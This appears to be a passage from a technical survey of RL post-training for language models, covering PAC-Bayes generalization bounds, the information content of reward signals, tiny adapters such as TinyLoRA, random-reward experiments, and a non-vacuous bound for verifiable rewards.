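Every condition needs enough runs to rule out chance. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference four times out of five takes about 16 runs per condition. The test set also needs to be large enough. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500, so a 30-problem contest is too small to resolve a difference of a few points unless the researcher pools several years of new problems.

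## PAC-Bayes bounds and why most are vacuous for fine-tuned models

A test set measures how well a tuned model does on new prompts, but its prompts can't be used for training. A generalization bound is meant to give the same assurance from the training prompts alone. The most successful kind for neural networks is the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It needs no assumptions about smoothness, critics or learning rates, so the objections to the convergence theorems don't apply to it. It is still vacuous for most fine-tuned models, because training adjusts far more parameters than there are prompts.

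### Where the penalty comes from

Suppose a developer fixes a model $h$, then draws $m$ prompts independently and scores one response to each between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average score $\hat R(h)$ exceeds the expected score $R(h)$ by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\hat R(h)-R(h)\ge t\big]\le e^{-2mt^2}$$

With 10,000 prompts, the right-hand side is 5% at $t=0.012$, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

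Hoeffding's inequality covers only a model chosen before the prompts, and training chooses the model afterwards. If 1,000 models answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. For any single model, the inequality puts the chance of such a large gap between measured and true accuracy below 1%, but that limit doesn't apply to a model picked from the 1,000 for its high score.

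The standard remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses it to cover $M$ models at once, at the price of adding $\ln M$ to the numerator of the penalty. The models needn't share the risk equally. Before seeing the data, the developer can give each model a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to that and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

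$$R(h)\ge\hat R(h)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give this short proof and take the weights from a code. If a code fixed in advance describes $h$ in $C(h)$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-C(h)}$ add up to at most 1. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $C(h)\ln2$. (The extra $2\ln C(h)$ in the bound by Zhu and colleagues pays for stating how long the description is.) Leaving out the small $\delta$ term, the penalty is

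$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}\approx0.59\sqrt{\frac Cm}$$

so it depends only on the number of bits per prompt.

### The smallest ordinary LoRA

Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters when applied throughout a model with a few billion weights. At 16 bits each, these parameters take 48 million bits, or 4,800 bits per prompt with 10,000 training prompts, and the penalty is about 41. If the tuned model answered every training prompt correctly, the bound would guarantee an accuracy of at least −40, which is vacuous because accuracy can't be negative.

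Rounding the numbers more coarsely doesn't help enough, because even one bit per number leaves a penalty of 10. Zhu and colleagues found the bound vacuous for a rank-1 LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter model at every level of rounding they tried. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 with the same 10,000 prompts requires a description of at most about 290 bits, or 18 numbers at 16 bits each. Keeping all 48 million bits would require 1.7 billion prompts. TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that can train as little as one number, could conceivably fit within 290 bits.

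For a model that memorises, the penalty is close to the real drop in accuracy on new questions, so little of it comes from a loose proof. About 10,000 bits are enough to store the answers to 10,000 yes/no questions. A model that did this would score 100% on those questions and 50% on new ones, where the bound guarantees 41%. A rank-1 LoRA has room for 4,800 such sets of answers. A bound that depends only on the LoRA's size and training score can't rule out memorisation, even if the LoRA learned something simple and general.

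### Prior, posterior and KL

The description-length bound charges for specifying one exact setting of the weights, which is wasteful if many nearby settings work equally well. The general PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over a whole distribution of models instead. The developer fixes a prior $P$ over models before seeing the data. Training then produces a posterior $Q$, such as the tuned weights plus random noise, which needn't have anything to do with Bayes' rule. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, state a simple version due to Olivier Catoni. Rewritten for rewards, it is

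$$\Pr\Big[\forall Q:\;\mathbb E_{Q}[R]\ge\mathbb E_{Q}[\hat R]-\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\tfrac1\delta\Big)-\frac{1}{8m\lambda}\Big]\ge1-\delta$$

for any positive $\lambda$ fixed in advance. At the best $\lambda$, the penalty is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/2m}$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which recovers the earlier bound.

The proof replaces the union bound with the inequality $\mathbb E_Q[F]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^F]$, which holds for any function $F$ of the model. Hoeffding's argument bounds the average over $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the data, and the KL term accounts for the change from $P$ to $Q$.

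Suppose both distributions add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every trained parameter, with $P$ centred on the base model and $Q$ on the tuned one. If training moved the parameters a distance $D$, the KL divergence is $D^2/2\sigma^2$, regardless of the number of parameters. With 10,000 prompts, keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 200, so $D$ can be at most $20\sigma$. But noise on 3 million parameters has a length of about $1{,}732\sigma$, so the model would have to stay accurate under random noise about 87 times as large as the change from training.

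For full fine-tuning, allowing noise in the weights can greatly reduce the penalty. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO moved a model with 4 billion weights a distance of 1.84. Describing the weights at 16 bits each gives a penalty of about 1,500 for 10,000 prompts. The penalty would be 9.2 if the model stayed accurate under noise of 0.001 per weight, the scale that worked best when Dailey and colleagues trained a different model on Sudoku. This is still vacuous, but it is lower than the penalty for the rank-1 LoRA described bit by bit.

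### What the prior may know

The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses $P$ without using the training prompts. Centring $P$ on the base model is fine as long as that model was not trained on those prompts. If pretraining included the prompts with their answers, a model could score 100% on them with almost no update, and the bound would wrongly guarantee nearly 99% on new prompts. There is evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on MATH-500, which would invalidate a bound computed on those problems with that model as the prior.

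A common compromise is to train the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the resulting bound is usually close to the one a developer would get by using the second part as a test set. The posterior hardly moves from the prior, so nearly all the learning happens when the prior is trained. They also prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. If the prior gives good models too little probability, no training method can produce a good bound.

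Holding out 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts as an ordinary test set gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points for one finished model of any size, which is hard for a PAC-Bayes bound to improve on. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when prompts are scarce, or when the aim is to explain generalization as well as measure it.

The bound also doesn't depend on which training algorithm produced the weights, so two methods that reach the same weights have the same guarantee. An algorithm can improve the guarantee only by achieving a better training score or a smaller update.

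### Non-vacuous bounds for pretraining

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, and compressed the difference between its random starting weights and its trained ones. Their method, SubLoRA, uses a fixed random projection to generate low-rank updates from a much shorter vector. They tried vectors of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 values and compressed the result. They also had to record which of 576 combinations of settings they had used, which added only about 9 bits.

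The loss, in bits, was $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives the correct token, averaged over tokens. It has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small amount $\alpha$ of uniform guessing. With $\alpha=0.1$ and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss can vary by at most 18.8 bits. They counted each document as one sample, because the tokens within a document aren't independent.

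| | SubLoRA | Ordinary training | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Bits per token on held-out text | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Bound on next-token error | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |

The bound is better for the worse of the two trained models. Only SubLoRA's bound is non-vacuous, but its model often generated ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models have better bounds, but their evidence is slight. Across five models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the bound on bits per token ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12, with no steady trend, although they tuned the larger models less.

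Their appendix bounds the error of a fine-tuned GPT-2 at 35.3% on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and 38.9% on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. Whether a bound counts as non-vacuous can depend on the baseline. Both bounds beat a coin toss, but about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" has an error of only about 30%. On QQP, always giving the more common answer has an error of about 37%, which is only slightly worse than the bound.

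Later work mainly increased the number of samples by counting smaller units of text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count every token as a sample, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. This gives non-vacuous bounds for the LLaMA 2 models with no compression beyond rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The bound is 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion one, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing. Because the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, describing the largest model takes only about 0.12 bits per token. The rank-1 LoRA needed 4,800 bits per prompt, which is why success in pretraining doesn't carry over to fine-tuning.

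The token-level guarantee is also narrower, because it covers new continuations of contexts in the training text but not new contexts. For comparison, the same method gives a bound of 11.3 for a table of token frequencies that ignores context, and 10.49 for SubLoRA. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the variance of the loss as well as its range. It argues that generalization improves when models and datasets grow together, because the variance and the rounding error both fall.

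### What reinforcement learning adds

In pretraining, the loss depends only on the model and the document, but in RL the reward also depends on which response the model happens to sample. Each model also samples from a different distribution, so its responses can't be treated as data drawn in advance. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing the random noise first and treating each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model.

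The rollouts in $\hat R(h)$ must be fresh responses from the final model to the training prompts. The reward curve from the training log can't be used, because earlier policies generated most of the logged responses.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. A further difficulty is that this network was trained on responses from earlier policies, so it may be unreliable on responses from the current one.

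### A bound for RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the objective $J$, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty. The penalty averages $\ell$, the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. To control extreme values, some implementations clip $\ell$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which is a different operation from PPO's clipping of the importance ratio. With $m$ prompts and $n$ rollouts per prompt, the bound is

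$$\begin{aligned}|\hat J-J^\star|\le\;&\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(8/\delta)}{2m}}}_{\text{sampling}}\\&+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[\mathcal C]\,\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{clipping}}\end{aligned}$$

$\hat J$ uses the reward model and the clipped penalty, while $J^\star$ uses the true reward and the exact penalty. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution. $\mathcal C$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution, as the root mean square of the ratio between the probabilities the two assign to a prompt and response. The last term is the average amount by which $|\ell|$ exceeds the threshold. Only the sampling term shrinks with more prompts or rollouts.

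| Quantity | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|
| $m$, $n$, $\beta$, $\tau$ | Yes, the developer sets them |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | Yes, after choosing a prior and a posterior |
| $\mathcal C$ | Only roughly, because a few rare responses can dominate it |
| $L$ | Usually not, because a preference doesn't reveal the true reward of either response |
| Average excess over $\tau$ | It can be estimated from rollouts, which may miss rare extremes |

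Tang and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ usually can't be observed. They report no experiments and don't evaluate the bound on any model. For the rank-1 LoRA with 10,000 prompts and 8 rollouts each, the sampling term is about 55 even without a KL penalty.

The reward-shift term can be just as loose. If $D$ is the KL divergence, over whole responses, of the policy from the one that generated the reward model's training responses, then $\mathcal C$ is at least $e^{D/2}$, or about 148 at $D=10$. With a typical reward model error of 0.1, the term is then at least 14.8, although rewards lie between 0 and 1.

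Tang and colleagues show that the KL term is at most $\ln M$ when a developer chooses among $M$ checkpoints. But the checkpoints must not depend on the evaluation prompts, so in practice those prompts are again a test set. Tang and colleagues also approximate late training as Gaussian noise around an optimum. If training narrowed the spread of each of 3 million parameters to a tenth of the prior's, this alone would give a penalty of about 16 for 10,000 prompts, before the rollout and clipping factors.

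The proof of the general bound has two gaps that both look repairable. First, it optimizes $\lambda$ separately for each posterior, although its argument holds only for a single $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ from a finite list set in advance would repair this and add a small logarithmic term to the bound. Second, the proof averages over policies as if they shared one set of rollouts, without specifying how a single random draw produces responses from all of them. The fixed noise used by Zhu and colleagues would provide a way to do this.

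A developer can avoid much of the bound. PAC-Bayes bounds hold regardless of how the policy was trained, so a developer can train with a KL penalty and then evaluate the reward alone, which removes the clipping term. People can also grade a sample of the current policy's responses, which estimates the reward model's error directly and makes $\mathcal C$ unnecessary. If the reward comes from a checker that never makes mistakes, the reward-shift term is zero.

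### What a vacuous bound can suggest

The bound's most useful feature may be the way it divides sampling error. Prompt error shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ and rollout error as $1/\sqrt{mn}$, so unlimited rollouts can do no more than halve the sampling term compared with one rollout per prompt. Four times as many prompts would also halve it. If each rollout costs the same and reading a prompt costs nothing, the best choice is one rollout per prompt. If reading a prompt is expensive, Tang and colleagues derive

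$$n^\star=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{cost of reading a prompt}}{\text{cost of one rollout}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

Eight rollouts per prompt would be best only if processing a prompt took as much compute as generating 23 rollouts. Reasoning models usually generate far more tokens than their prompts contain, so the rule nearly always gives one rollout per prompt.

This rule applies to evaluating a finished policy, not to training, because GRPO needs a group of rollouts for each prompt. The rule doesn't need PAC-Bayes, because it follows from the variance of an average score over $m$ prompts with $n$ rollouts each. That variance is $\sigma_p^2/m+\sigma_r^2/(mn)$, where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the pass rate between prompts and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between rollouts on one prompt. Tang and colleagues use the same two variances in a refined version of their rule. A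 developer can check the rule without any training by collecting 64 rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts, drawing smaller samples with different splits between prompts and rollouts per prompt, and seeing which split estimates the overall average best.

Their rule for the clipping threshold is less convincing. It chooses $\tau$ so that the share of clipped log-ratios is

$$2\Big(1+\tfrac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}$$

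At 95% confidence with 8 rollouts per prompt, this is 4% for 10,000 prompts and 50% for 64. For 16 prompts it exceeds 100%, and the rule sets $\tau$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The rule minimizes a worst-case limit on evaluation error, but there is no evidence that it also improves the trained policy. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the threshold comes from the same sample.

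The predicted scaling with the square root of bits per prompt is more interesting, because the real gap could follow it even though the bound is far too large. A researcher could train LoRAs on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 prompts from one source, then compare each model's accuracy on its training prompts with its accuracy on new ones, using fresh rollouts for both. If the gap follows the formula, it should halve each time the number of prompts quadruples. With a fixed number of training steps, the model also sees each prompt more often in a smaller set, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with a fixed number of passes through the data. For the same number of prompts, a rank-16 LoRA should have about four times the gap of a rank-1 LoRA. If the two gaps were about the same, the nominal size of the update wouldn't control generalization.

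## How much information a reward signal carries

The PAC-Bayes penalty for a LoRA depends on how many bits the adapter could hold, but training may supply far fewer. A checker that marks each rollout right or wrong supplies at most one bit per rollout. Some researchers have therefore concluded that a very small adapter should be enough for RL, and experiments support this. The one-bit limit doesn't imply that RL is a very inefficient way to make a model more capable, though other researchers have concluded that it must be.

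### Counting the bits

The information in a reward is the uncertainty that it removes. If a policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average information in a 0/1 reward, in bits, is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
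| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A success on a hard prompt is very informative, but it is so rare that the average stays low.

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, used this idea to limit what a whole run can learn, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. Let $f$ be the unknown rule that decides which responses earn a reward. The gradient estimate $g$ from one rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage $\hat A$. The policy wrote the rollout, so to anyone who knows the policy and the training history, the text reveals nothing new about $f$. Only the advantage does, and therefore

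$$I(g;f\mid\text{history})\le H(\hat A\mid\text{history})$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the gradient carries about $f$. When the algorithm subtracts a group's mean reward, each advantage depends on every reward in the group. But 32 advantages calculated from 32 rewards of 0 or 1 can't carry more than 32 bits in total.

The limits for separate groups add up. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If the pass rate had stayed at 1%, the limit would have been about 26,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could store about 6 million bits, about 19 times the most the rewards could carry.

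The limit on the supply of bits is a theorem, but the conclusion about adapters isn't. The 320,000 bits are enough to reconstruct the final policy for someone who has the base model, the prompts and the random seeds, and who reruns the training. They don't show that a rank-1 change to the weights can produce the same policy, or that gradient descent would find it. (Nor do they rescue the generalization bound, since even 32 bits per prompt would give a description-length penalty of about 3.3.)

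### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. The first RL tests used the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH. Schulman avoided Qwen models in those tests because their pretraining data included material that improves maths performance. On both datasets, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise.

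A larger experiment used DeepMath, a harder set of about 103,000 problems, to train Qwen3-8B-Base with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves were almost identical for every rank and for full fine-tuning. Results on the AIME 2024 and 2025 contests were also similar, and both kinds of training produced longer responses with backtracking and self-checking.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning strengthens the information argument. On two large sets of written responses, low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. A token of text typically carries about one bit for a language model, so 10,000 written solutions of 500 tokens each would carry about 5 million bits, nearly as much as a rank-1 adapter could hold. If small adapters had also sufficed for these larger datasets, the RL result could have been explained without the low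 information content of rewards.

In both supervised training and RL on MATH, LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention layers than when applied to the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. Even at rank 1, an attention-only adapter for this model has about 1 million parameters, or three for every bit of reward. The shortfall must therefore come from something other than limited capacity, such as how easily gradient descent can use those layers.

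The rank-1 adapter still had room to spare, so the result leaves open how small an adapter can be.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the closest rank-$r$ approximation to $W$, obtained from its singular value decomposition. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which different layers can share. If every layer shares them, the whole model has $u$ trained parameters, and $u$ can be as low as 1. The main experiments used $r=2$.

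They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions:

| Trained parameters | RL | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance. It worked best with at least a million parameters.

The bit count implied that a small adapter would be enough, but it greatly overestimated the capacity needed. The run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four samples each, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than 1/400 of that. Most of the improvement evidently required very little information beyond what the base model already contained.

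The size of the improvement is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K accuracy as 76% in this experiment but as 88.2% in their results for training on MATH, where the 13-parameter model scored 91.8%. The gain is therefore either 15 points or 3.6. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Accuracy averaged over GSM8K and five harder benchmarks was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, although the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores come from another paper.

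The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only maths. They propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

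They explain the gap between RL and supervised training by arguing that a written solution doesn't indicate which features matter, so the model has to absorb irrelevant details too. RL rewards features unrelated to success about as often as it penalises them, so their effects cancel over many samples. But the written solutions also came from outside the model, which could make them harder to learn with few parameters whatever the loss. A useful control would be the filtered method of Samineni and colleagues, which trains on the model's own correct responses. Its loss covers every token, but the only new information is which responses were correct. If this method also worked with 13 parameters, the source of the text would explain more of the gap than the choice between RL and supervised learning.

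### From a limit to a forecast

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord applies the same count to training efficiency. He estimates that each token of pretraining text supplies up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A reasoning model may generate 10,000 tokens before it receives one reward, and an agent working on a long task may generate a million. The reward therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token in the first case and 0.000001 in the second. Ord concludes that the move to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

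Rewards carry even less information when the pass rate is low. At a 1% pass rate, about 12 rollouts supply one bit. A model that had to learn language by guessing each next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would initially need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of one success, whereas supervised training would reveal the right token every time.

These figures are reasonable as limits on information. Using them to forecast capability requires assuming that a model improves roughly in proportion to the bits it receives. The proof doesn't establish that assumption, and there are good reasons to reject it.

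One reason is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in pretraining text, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, has little to do with any particular task, while a reward depends only on success at the task. The noise in the resulting updates averages out with enough rollouts, whereas a model may never learn the task from more forum comments.

Shannon information also takes no account of computation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a maths problem determines its own answer. A reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told the answer, yet a language model may be unable to work it out. Training can make the model better at using information already in the prompt, and the bits in the reward don't measure that improvement.

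Two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B both had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, so their rewards initially carried about the same amount of information. After the same RL training on correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

Ord anticipated part of this objection in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, cautioning that the count gives only a maximum, that some information is more useful than the rest, and that RL had already produced impressive results. He forecasts that RL will bring depth in the tasks developers train on but fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. The bit count doesn't prove this either, but it is more plausible than general stagnation. Testing it would require tracking performance on tasks that developers had not trained on.

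Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* bases a separate forecast on benchmark results instead of bits. It estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute, and concludes that such increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate comes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. It adds that better algorithms can change how steeply performance rises with compute, citing a study in which a newer method's accuracy rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. RL can also let a model do tasks that it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

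Reasoning models have continued to improve quickly. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. This improvement is hard to reconcile with a forecast that RL-trained models would soon stagnate. The comparison doesn't isolate the efficiency of RL, because successive models can also differ in pretraining, architecture and data.

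### Improvement from zero bits

Random rewards are the most extreme test of the supposed link between bits and capability. Mao and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent coin flips and no training decision depends on the checker, the rewards carry no information about correctness. Replacing the checker wouldn't change the distribution of training runs.

They still found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, where leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, from the start of a late pretraining stage with more curated data, began at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

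The effect varied erratically across twelve checkpoints from that stage, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three. The largest of twelve averages is probably partly luck. However, the checkpoint with that average also gained 13.7 points on average in a separate 16-run experiment that used random rewards on a fixed set of its own rollouts. An earlier checkpoint trained on the same rollouts and rewards gained only 2.9.

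Averages are the right figures to use here, because picking the best run by its test score reintroduces information about correctness. Choosing one of $N$ runs conveys up to $\log_2 N$ bits, or 3 bits for eight runs. In this experiment, even so few bits could make the difference between getting a model that had hardly changed and getting one that was right three quarters of the time.

Since the rewards carried no information, the improvement had to come from the base model, the prompts and the text the model generated. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no recorded score exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently elicited mathematical behaviour that random updates could sometimes strengthen, though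 the exact mechanism is unknown.

These results are consistent with the limit on information in the reward, but they show that the average improvement can be large even when that limit is zero. A general upper limit on capability gained therefore can't be a constant times the number of bits.

### Rewards with more than one bit

RL isn't fundamentally limited to one bit per rollout either. *LoRA Without Regret* notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract much more from each episode. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that graded scores can also carry more, with a maximum of 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and 16 bits for a 16-bit number. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, feedback on every token of a 1,024-token response could carry about 17,600 bits.

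Such maximums are a poor guide to what a model learns. A 16-bit score whose last ten bits are noise is no more useful than a 6-bit score. Partial credit helps mainly when it distinguishes between responses that a 0/1 checker would all mark wrong, because a group with identical rewards provides no gradient.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used partial credit to train a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. A program that compiled but failed verification still earned some reward. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430, but this average includes partial credit for programs that only compiled, so it doesn't show how much the verification rate improved.

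Researchers could test the capacity argument by comparing the adapter sizes needed for token-level feedback and 0/1 rewards on the same prompts. If richer feedback causes a model to absorb more information, token-level feedback should need a larger adapter. If 13 parameters worked equally well for both, the amount of information in the feedback wouldn't determine the necessary size.

### Selecting a behaviour or teaching one

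Suppose a base model can already follow any of 1,024 procedures, and one of them solves the task. Identifying that procedure takes 10 bits, whether it is a simple formatting rule or a sophisticated method of proof, because the base model's weights already encode the procedure and the 10 bits only specify which one to use.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) applied this kind of selection to real models. Its method, RandOpt, adds random noise to a model's weights to create thousands of variants, scores each on a small training set, and keeps the best 50, which vote on every answer. RandOpt takes no gradient steps. Choosing 50 variants out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

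Voting accounts for part of that success. RandOpt did much worse with only the single best variant, and the other methods also improved when given a vote over 50 samples. Part of the gain was also superficial. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from correcting the answer format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. RandOpt also failed on very small models and on models without pretraining, which is what we would expect if it can only select abilities that pretraining has put within reach.

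Selection can still take many attempts when feedback is sparse. If the model tries its 1,024 procedures at random, a 0/1 reward takes about 1,000 attempts on average to identify the right one. A single worked answer is enough if only one procedure could have produced it. RL really is inefficient in this case because the model rarely tries the right procedure, which is the same obstacle that coverage measures.

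For supervised training, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^\star)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, and the second is the loss the finished model would have on $n$ new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing yes/no answers at random, with a loss of one bit per answer, and ends up making no errors. It absorbs about 20 bits if it masters the task after 20 examples and about 900 bits if it needs 900, even though its accuracy before and after training is the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to develop this distinction, associating small amounts of absorbed information with eliciting an existing ability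 and large amounts with teaching a new one.

TinyLoRA could provide a similar measurement for RL. The size of the smallest adapter that recovers most of the gain from full fine-tuning gives an upper limit on how many bits that gain requires, given the base model. Researchers could compare this size for a familiar skill, such as school arithmetic, and for a game whose rules they invented after pretraining. If RL needed only a few dozen parameters for both, the small adapters in the maths experiments would no longer be evidence that RL merely selected an existing skill.

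## A non-vacuous generalization bound for verifiable rewards

The description-length penalty depends on the number of bits used to describe the adapter per training prompt, so a developer can tighten the bound by shrinking the adapter or using more prompts. In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues did both, and obtained the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for RLVR on a model with billions of parameters. The penalties they report match those calculated from their published sizes. But the bounds assume that the base model is independent of the training prompts, which is doubtful. A modest test set also gives a much tighter guarantee.

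### Sampling as a fixed function

Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to apply the same random noise to every model. For each possible next token, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the token's log-probability, then output the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.59, 0.20 and −1.91, so the second token is selected because its total is highest. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the same noise gives −0.12, −0.72 and −2.83, and the first token is selected. With one noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position, the whole response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. Nobody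 has to generate this noise in practice, because ordinary sampling produces responses with the same distribution.

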